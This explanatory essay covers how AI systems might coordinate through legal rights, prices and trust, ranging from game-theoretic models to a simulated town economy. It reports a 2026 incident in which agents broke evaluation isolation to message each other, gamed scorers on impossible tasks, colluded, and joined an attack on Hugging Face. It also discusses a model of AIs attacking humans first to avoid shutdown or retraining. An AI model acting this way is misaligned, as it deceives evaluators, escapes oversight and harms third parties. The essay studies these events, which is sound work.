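Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply a similar distinction to relations between humans and advanced AI systems. They worry about an AI whose goals differ from those of its owners. The owners have reason to shut it down or retrain it, so it has reason to resist, and each side may strike first. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack.

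A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example, and either side could sue if the other didn't deliver. In the model, each such exchange is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

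Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They consider contract rights "mostly useless" without property rights, "including currency", because someone could immediately confiscate whatever an AI earned. Property would also give an AI something to lose, so courts could use the threat of fines to deter it from breaking the law.

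The peaceful outcome depends on patience more than their model suggests. They leave out discounting, which means giving less weight to later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange is worth 3 and trade continues after each one with probability *δ*, the expected total is 3/(1 − *δ*). That is more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack only if *δ* is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of possible exchanges makes trade the better choice. If each exchange is worth 300, the threshold falls to 0.94, so the argument is stronger when trade is very valuable.

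Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack also remains an equilibrium. Suppose long-term trade is worth 6,000 to each side. If one side thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will attack, it does better by attacking. Legal rights might reduce this fear by showing that humans intend to trade. But they would do little to protect humans from an AI powerful enough to win a war with almost no losses, or from one that had nothing left to gain from trading with them.

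Filan asks whether AI systems could rely on reputation instead of contracts, since a seller that cheats one customer may lose many others. Salib agrees that reputation matters a lot in today's economy, but he thinks it works best in small communities where the same people deal with each other repeatedly. Complex trade between strangers is harder to build without courts. This fits the earlier evidence that language models made poor use of their partners' records, although better models might use them better.

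For the proposal to work for trade among AI systems, courts must be able to enforce judgments against them. A program that can copy itself to computers around the world may be harder to find and punish than a person. Salib and Goldstein also warn that the incentives could break down if AI systems coordinate easily with many copies of themselves. Their case for property therefore depends partly on AIs turning out to be worse at coordinating than Dai expects.

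### Will coordination improve gradually?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, agrees that some AI systems will eventually coordinate with each other much better than humans do. But he expects this ability to grow gradually, and he doesn't think it follows automatically from greater intelligence. He predicts that when humans hand over control of most of the world to AI systems, those systems will be only modestly better at coordination than people. Until then, they would mostly work within a system of laws, compromise and trade, because even the powerful usually lose less that way than by going to war.

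A critic replied that gradual growth doesn't rule out Dai's conclusion, because sufficiently advanced AI systems could still end up acting as a single agent even if today's systems can't merge. Barnett answered that people would then see power gradually concentrate in fewer hands, rather than suddenly face a unified agent. He argued that they would notice some of the harm before it became extreme and could act to stop it.

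The critic seems right about where coordination will end up, and Barnett seems right that how it gets there matters. If coordination improves slowly, AI systems could form close arrangements with their most frequent partners and continue to pay strangers, so property law would matter for a long time. But it wouldn't necessarily protect those outside the closest arrangements. European powers often fought one another in the colonial era, yet they still divided up much of Africa and Asia at the expense of the people who lived there.

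Gradual improvement in ability might also have sudden effects. In Duclaux and colleagues' calculations, a tiny increase in how visible programs were to each other moved them from universal defection to full cooperation. If real AI systems have a threshold like this, people watching how they trade might see little change until it is too late to respond in the way Barnett hopes.

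## Prices as information, and agents that already share goals

Two AI systems that have merged, or that trust each other enough to help each other without payment, must still decide which of their projects get their limited computing power. If a merged agent runs as many scattered copies, the copies must also pool what each of them knows. Prices can help with both problems, even if no copy would cheat another.

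### A price that nobody pays

Suppose a planner has 10 units of compute to spend on two tasks, A and B. The first unit spent on task A adds 9 to the planner's goal, the second 8, the third 7, and so on. The first unit spent on task B adds 6, the second 5, the third 4, and so on. The planner wants the highest total.

One way to find it is to announce a price per unit and ask whoever runs each task how many units are worth at least that much:

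| Price | Units for A | Units for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Demand skips from 11 to 9. But at a price of 3, the last unit requested for each task is worth exactly 3, so withholding it from either task causes no net loss after counting the price. The planner can therefore grant one of these two units and withhold the other. If task A gets 7 units and task B gets 3, the total is 42 + 15 = 57, and no other division does better. An even split would give 55.

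Economists call this price of 3 the *shadow price* of compute, the amount that one more unit would add to the total. An eleventh unit would go to the task that had just missed out, where it would add 3.

The method works because a price splits one large problem into several small ones. Let *a* and *b* be the units given to the two tasks, and *V*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) and *V*<sub>B</sub>(*b*) the value they produce. The planner wants to maximize *V*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) + *V*<sub>B</sub>(*b*) without using more than 10 units. With a price *λ* on each unit, whoever runs task A only has to maximize

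*V*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) − *λa*,

and whoever runs task B only has to maximize *V*<sub>B</sub>(*b*) − *λb*. Neither needs to know anything about the other task. The planner needs to know only the two requests, and it adjusts *λ* until they add up to 10.

Now suppose a third task, C, is added. Its first two units are worth 8 and 7, and further units are worth nothing. At a price of 3, total demand is now 13 units, so the planner raises the price to 4. Task A drops to 6 units and task B to 2, without the people running them needing to know about C. That leaves 2 units for C, and the total value rises from 57 to 65.

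Friedrich Hayek made this point about ordinary markets in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If a source of tin fails, the people who use tin only need to know that it has become more expensive to start using less of it. But shadow prices don't require a market. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out such prices in the late 1930s, after a plywood trust asked him how to divide work among its machines.

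The planner doesn't need prices when there are only two short lists of numbers, because it could ask for both lists. Prices save effort when there are many tasks and their values keep changing. AI systems can exchange much longer lists than factory managers can, so a merged agent would probably need prices less than a large company does. But to send such a list, each copy would first have to work out what every possible amount of compute was worth to it, whereas with a price it only has to consider amounts near the one it would choose.

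Prices also fail for some problems. Suppose the planner could instead use all 10 units for one large training run, which would be worth 60 with every unit and nothing otherwise. This total beats 57, but no price produces that allocation. The run is worth its cost only at a price of 6 or less per unit, and at those prices demand from task A is still at least 3 units, so the planner has to compare the totals directly.

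### When the parts need a budget

Nobody in this example paid anything or needed a budget or ledger. The people running the tasks compared a price with what they knew and answered honestly because they wanted what the planner wanted. A merged agent could use prices this way throughout without having any money.

Whoever runs task A is less likely to answer honestly if they care more about task A than about the total, and might claim that every unit is worth 9. The planner can discourage this by giving each task a budget of credits and charging for compute, so that asking for more now leaves less for later. But the result then depends on how the planner divided the credits. If task B's budget is too large, whoever runs it will take units that would be worth more elsewhere.

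Such credits differ from the money a paperclip maximizer could use to hire agents with other goals. They only direct resources that the issuer already controls, and the issuer can cancel them. An outsider who acquired a million of a merged agent's credits would have no influence over it unless the agent had a reason to honour them. So AI systems might use prices constantly and still give wealthy outsiders very little power.

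### A currency for food banks

In 2005, Feeding America, a charity that supplies more than 200 food banks across the United States, introduced a currency among the food banks, which share a common purpose. The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped design it, describes the change in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017).

Until then, food banks had waited in a queue. When one reached the front, Feeding America offered it a truckload of whatever was available, which it could accept or refuse. Feeding America knew roughly how many poor people each food bank served, but not what was already in its warehouse, because food banks got most of their food from other donors. So it could easily offer potatoes to a food bank that already had plenty.

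Under the new system, each food bank receives a currency called shares, in proportion to the need in its area. It can make sealed bids for truckloads of food twice a day, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. Bids can be negative, so a food bank can earn shares by taking food that nobody else wants. Each night, Feeding America redistributes the shares that food banks spent that day, again according to need. Small food banks can also get credit to bid for a whole truckload before they have saved enough shares.

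In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), Prendergast reports that food banks chose very different food from what they had received before. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Using a model of the bidding, he estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds. No food banks stayed in the queue for comparison, which makes it particularly hard to know how much of the increase in donations was due to the currency.

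Food banks value shares because they can spend them in later auctions, so within this group shares are a kind of money. Shares mainly help show how much each food bank needs a particular load, rather than prevent fraud. If Feeding America asked 200 directors to rate their need for a truckload of pasta from 1 to 10, it would probably get a lot of 9s and 10s, even if they all sincerely wanted to feed the hungry. A bid is more informative because it uses up shares that the food bank could have spent on something else.

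The system also separates how much each food bank gets from what it gets. Feeding America decides the first when it distributes shares, and the food banks decide the second when they bid. AI systems that had agreed on merger weights could do the same by issuing credits in proportion to those weights. In the earlier example with compute and energy, this would give each agent's goals the same resources as a merger would.

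### Markets inside computer systems

Google tried something similar with its own computers. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely et al., 2009) describes an experimental market in which engineering teams bid for long-term quotas of computing resources. Teams could bid for bundles, which helps when a job needs several resources and having only some of them would be useless.

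A program then simulated an auction. It started with a minimum price for each resource, set higher where computers were already busy, and raised the price of any resource for which demand exceeded supply until none was over-subscribed. Some teams moved their work from crowded clusters to emptier ones. Others paid a large premium to stay, because adapting their software to other clusters would have taken a lot of engineering work. A central planner could have seen which clusters were full but would have had more trouble finding out which teams could easily move. Stokely and colleagues called their results preliminary.

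Mark Miller and Eric Drexler had proposed going further in *Markets and Computation* (1988) by having programs themselves do the trading. A program would rent storage, buy processor time and charge other programs for its services. If somebody wrote a better program for a job, it could take customers from the old one, which would eventually be unable to pay its rent. Within one owner's computer, these payments could be internal credits. But Miller and Drexler also wanted programs with different owners to trade, and those payments would have to be worth something to each owner. Their design must limit how finely it divides the work, since a program shouldn't spend more computing power on bargaining than on the job.

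More recent proposals concern AI agents that act for different people. Tomašev and colleagues discuss a "sandbox economy" of digital markets for agents, which designers could partly separate from the human economy. One reason to separate them is that a crash among AI agents could spread before people had time to react. Automated trading probably caused a similar collapse in share prices in the "flash crash" of 2010. A special currency for agents might contain the damage if people controlled its exchange for ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest "mission economies", in which markets direct agents' work towards goals such as solving major social problems.

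Tomašev and colleagues give an example in which a price may not contain all the information an agent needs. Robot A offers to pay robot B for a task near B's location. B doesn't know whether the offer is fair, so it pays a third agent, C, for a summary of where other robots are and what they are doing. B would have less need for the summary if all nearby robots took part in an auction, because it could see what others were willing to pay. An auction would also reduce the advantage of being a better negotiator. This matters because, according to early evidence the paper cites, more capable AI assistants get better deals for their users.

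### Twelve hundred agents without a price

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents coordinated for several days with almost no trade. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult cybersecurity tasks, and intended the agents to work in isolation, but many of them found a way to exchange messages. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

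Each agent had its own task. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents working on them wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway. A trick that worked for one agent would probably work for others, so knowledge of what worked was the kind of shared good that self-interested agents usually undersupply.

METR found that most agents freely shared what they learned, even when this had no clear benefit for their own tasks. They preferred work that would also help them, but METR noticed none trying to free-ride on others. Explicit trades made up a "very small minority" of the activity. In one, two agents each agreed to keep a monitoring process running for the other.

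The agents used assignments and rules instead of prices. One agent with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the message board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of this work, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that traced back to it. The agents also developed conventions for naming the owner of a shared file, asking others to hold off, and vetoing a plan. When the owner of one file stopped responding, another agent checked how long its team had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and took over after nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

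Some agents ended their runs early, or risked breaking something they needed for their own task, so that others could learn from the result. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing its task, and by ending its run it can raise the chances of 100 others by 1 percentage point each. Ending the run lowers the agent's own expected passes by 0.05 and raises the others' combined total by 1. An agent that wants as many passes as possible across the group should end its run, while one that cares only about its own score should continue.

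Money would have done little to persuade an agent of the second kind. An agent whose run is about to end has no later round in which to spend a payment, so the payment would matter to it only if it cared about something that will continue without it.

The sacrifices were smaller than they may appear. Many of the agents thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer they weren't supposed to have. One agent with a large remaining budget concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to take part in a risky experiment, tried to delay it by two hours, and seems to have given in after a third agent pressed it to keep its word. The agent that had invented one type of experiment abandoned its own attempt because it judged the risk to its task too high.

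The lack of prices may be one reason agents duplicated work and sometimes got in each other's way. One agent gave others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another case, in which an agent complained that a second agent's processes were blocking a shared queue and that the second agent had ignored requests to pause them. Charging for places in the queue might have helped, but only if agents couldn't use it without paying.

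Prices probably wouldn't have corrected the agents' biggest mistake. The agents worked out within hours how to produce the answers the scorer required, but they kept going for days because they wrongly believed it would also check how they had produced them. If every agent has the same false belief about what is valuable, the prices they offer will reflect it.

### Why the agents helped each other

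Proof of identity or intentions doesn't explain much of this cooperation. For most of the period, any agent could post under any name. The agents introduced cryptographic signatures only on 13 July, after one had accidentally impersonated another. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had posted the keys needed to check their signatures, and they had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

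Training is a more likely explanation. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company had trained the main model involved to be more persistent and better at collaborating with other agents. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication began as "generalization from multi-agent training", meaning the models carried over habits from settings where they were allowed to work together. This is OpenAI's interpretation of its training records, not the result of an experiment that removed the multi-agent training. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

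Training could also have encouraged self-sacrifice. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a forum post that calls its own hypothesis bold and narrow, suggests that cooperative multi-agent training taught the models to give up individual reward. If every member of a team gets the same reward, training will favour an agent that ends its run whenever this helps the team enough. A commenter objected that companies usually reward a model for its own answer. OpenAI confirmed in its reports that it trained for collaboration, but it's unclear from them whether the agents shared rewards in this way.

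Another possibility is that the agents cooperated because they were nearly identical. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Nearly all the rest came from a single internal model. An agent facing a copy of itself might reason that the copy will probably make the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, an agent gains 2 if the other player cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating itself. Cooperating therefore looks better if the copy is more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate when the agent does. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

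Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) studied a version without this philosophical problem in *Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium*. Each program receives a single number that measures how different the two programs are, and can defect if the number is high. Submitting a cheating program therefore changes the number the other program receives. If B submits a program that always defects, B saves 1 but loses 2 whenever A's program defects in response to the number. B gains nothing by cheating if this happens at least half the time. Slight cheating is harder to deter because it makes the programs only slightly different. To deter B from submitting a program that defects 10% of the time, A's program must become at least 5 percentage points more likely to defect.

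Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of difference, this one number can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the other agent's code. They also found that simple neural networks could learn to cooperate this way, but only after training to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents. Without that training, the networks ended up defecting against each other.

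This work was an early study of agents that are only partly visible to each other. Duclaux and colleagues later extended it to programs that act on beliefs about their opponents. They cite the Hugging Face incident as a case of cooperation that looked irrational for the individual agents. They consider such cooperation a danger for developers who want AI systems to monitor one another, and suggest controlling how much the systems can learn about each other.

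The agents in July had no similarity score, but they recognised others with the same task as "exact duplicates" and formed teams with them. *Liquid intelligence* (2026), another forum post, doubts that reasoning about copies explains their behaviour. It cites experiments with public goods games, but its account of the results contradicts itself, so the experiments aren't much evidence either way. The post suggests instead that language models have a weak sense of where one agent ends and another begins, so an agent may treat a message from another as part of its own work. This might explain how quickly agents adopted each other's goals, but it fits less well with the agents that hesitated because they still had a chance of passing their own task.

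Whichever explanation is right, this cooperation took little effort because agents that mostly came from one model already tended to help each other. Systems from rival developers couldn't count on that. OpenAI found that even some copies read the message board, judged the activity unethical and refused to join. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, including those from other agents. If the training works, copies of its future models may need better evidence before they help each other.

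### A town where prices hardly moved

The July agents coordinated without prices, but other experiments give language models prices and money to see how they use them. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, September 2026) describes a simulated town run by 100 language-model agents. The town is based on the lakeside district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses and menus listing 3,981 items. The agents worked shifts, bought food and ran businesses, and the owners could change prices and wages. Most runs used the model Qwen3.8-27B and lasted two simulated weeks.

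Regmi and colleagues compared runs with few tourists to runs in which tourists arrived 12 times as often. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high with more tourists, because about 1.5 times as many businesses made sales and each earned about three times as much. Wages were only 3% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so they fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Owners changed about 0.3% of menu prices regardless of how many tourists came.

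In another set of runs, 20 randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 Nepalese rupees. Thirteen simulated days later, 96.7% of the money was unspent. The recipients had spent about 200 rupees more than the other agents, or 4% of the grant, and this difference could have been due to chance. Regmi and colleagues note that human households typically spend 20–50% of a windfall.

These agents could use money as a medium of exchange. Their attempts to use the economic tools, such as those for buying food and working shifts, succeeded about 96% of the time. But they rarely revised a price when conditions changed, and if prices don't change, no one can learn from them that something has become scarce. In the planner's example, task C got its compute only because the price rose from 3 to 4.

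Leaving prices unchanged is sometimes reasonable. If a restaurant can serve three times as many customers at the same cost per meal, there is no shortage for a higher price to signal, though the owner might still try charging more to increase profit. It's also unclear whether the agents should have spent the grant. People usually have unmet wants, but an agent may as well keep the cash if it can already afford everything it has a reason to buy.

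The agents also seemed to respond poorly to feedback when using another tool. Invitations to talk failed about 97% of the time, mostly because the simulation limited how many conversations an agent could be in. The error message explained this in plain words and appeared 3,894 times in one run, but the agents kept sending invitations at about the same rate.

Regmi and colleagues are cautious about what caused the fixed prices. Owners changed prices only about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 actions, but the simulation started with set menus and was partly designed to keep prices stable. Reminding owners that they could raise wages or prices might have changed the result, but the researchers didn't test this. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, though only six pairs of runs tested this. Replacing Qwen with another small model, gpt-oss-20b, changed every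 outcome they measured. Median wealth fell by 23%, and 62% more agents moved between wealth groups. The results therefore describe particular small models, and the most capable models of 2026 might behave quite differently.

Wealth rankings also changed more in longer runs. The correlation between agents' starting and final ranks was 0.96 after two weeks, 0.83 after 12 weeks, and 0.75 in the only run that lasted 26 weeks. Money moved between agents so slowly that a short experiment would not capture most of the movement.

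A market for AI agents doesn't have to rely on them to update prices. In Google's experiment, a program raised prices wherever demand exceeded supply, and the teams only had to decide what to buy. The same design might work for language models that forget to change a menu. The models would still have to buy less of what had become expensive. It's unclear from the town whether they would, because prices there hardly ever changed.
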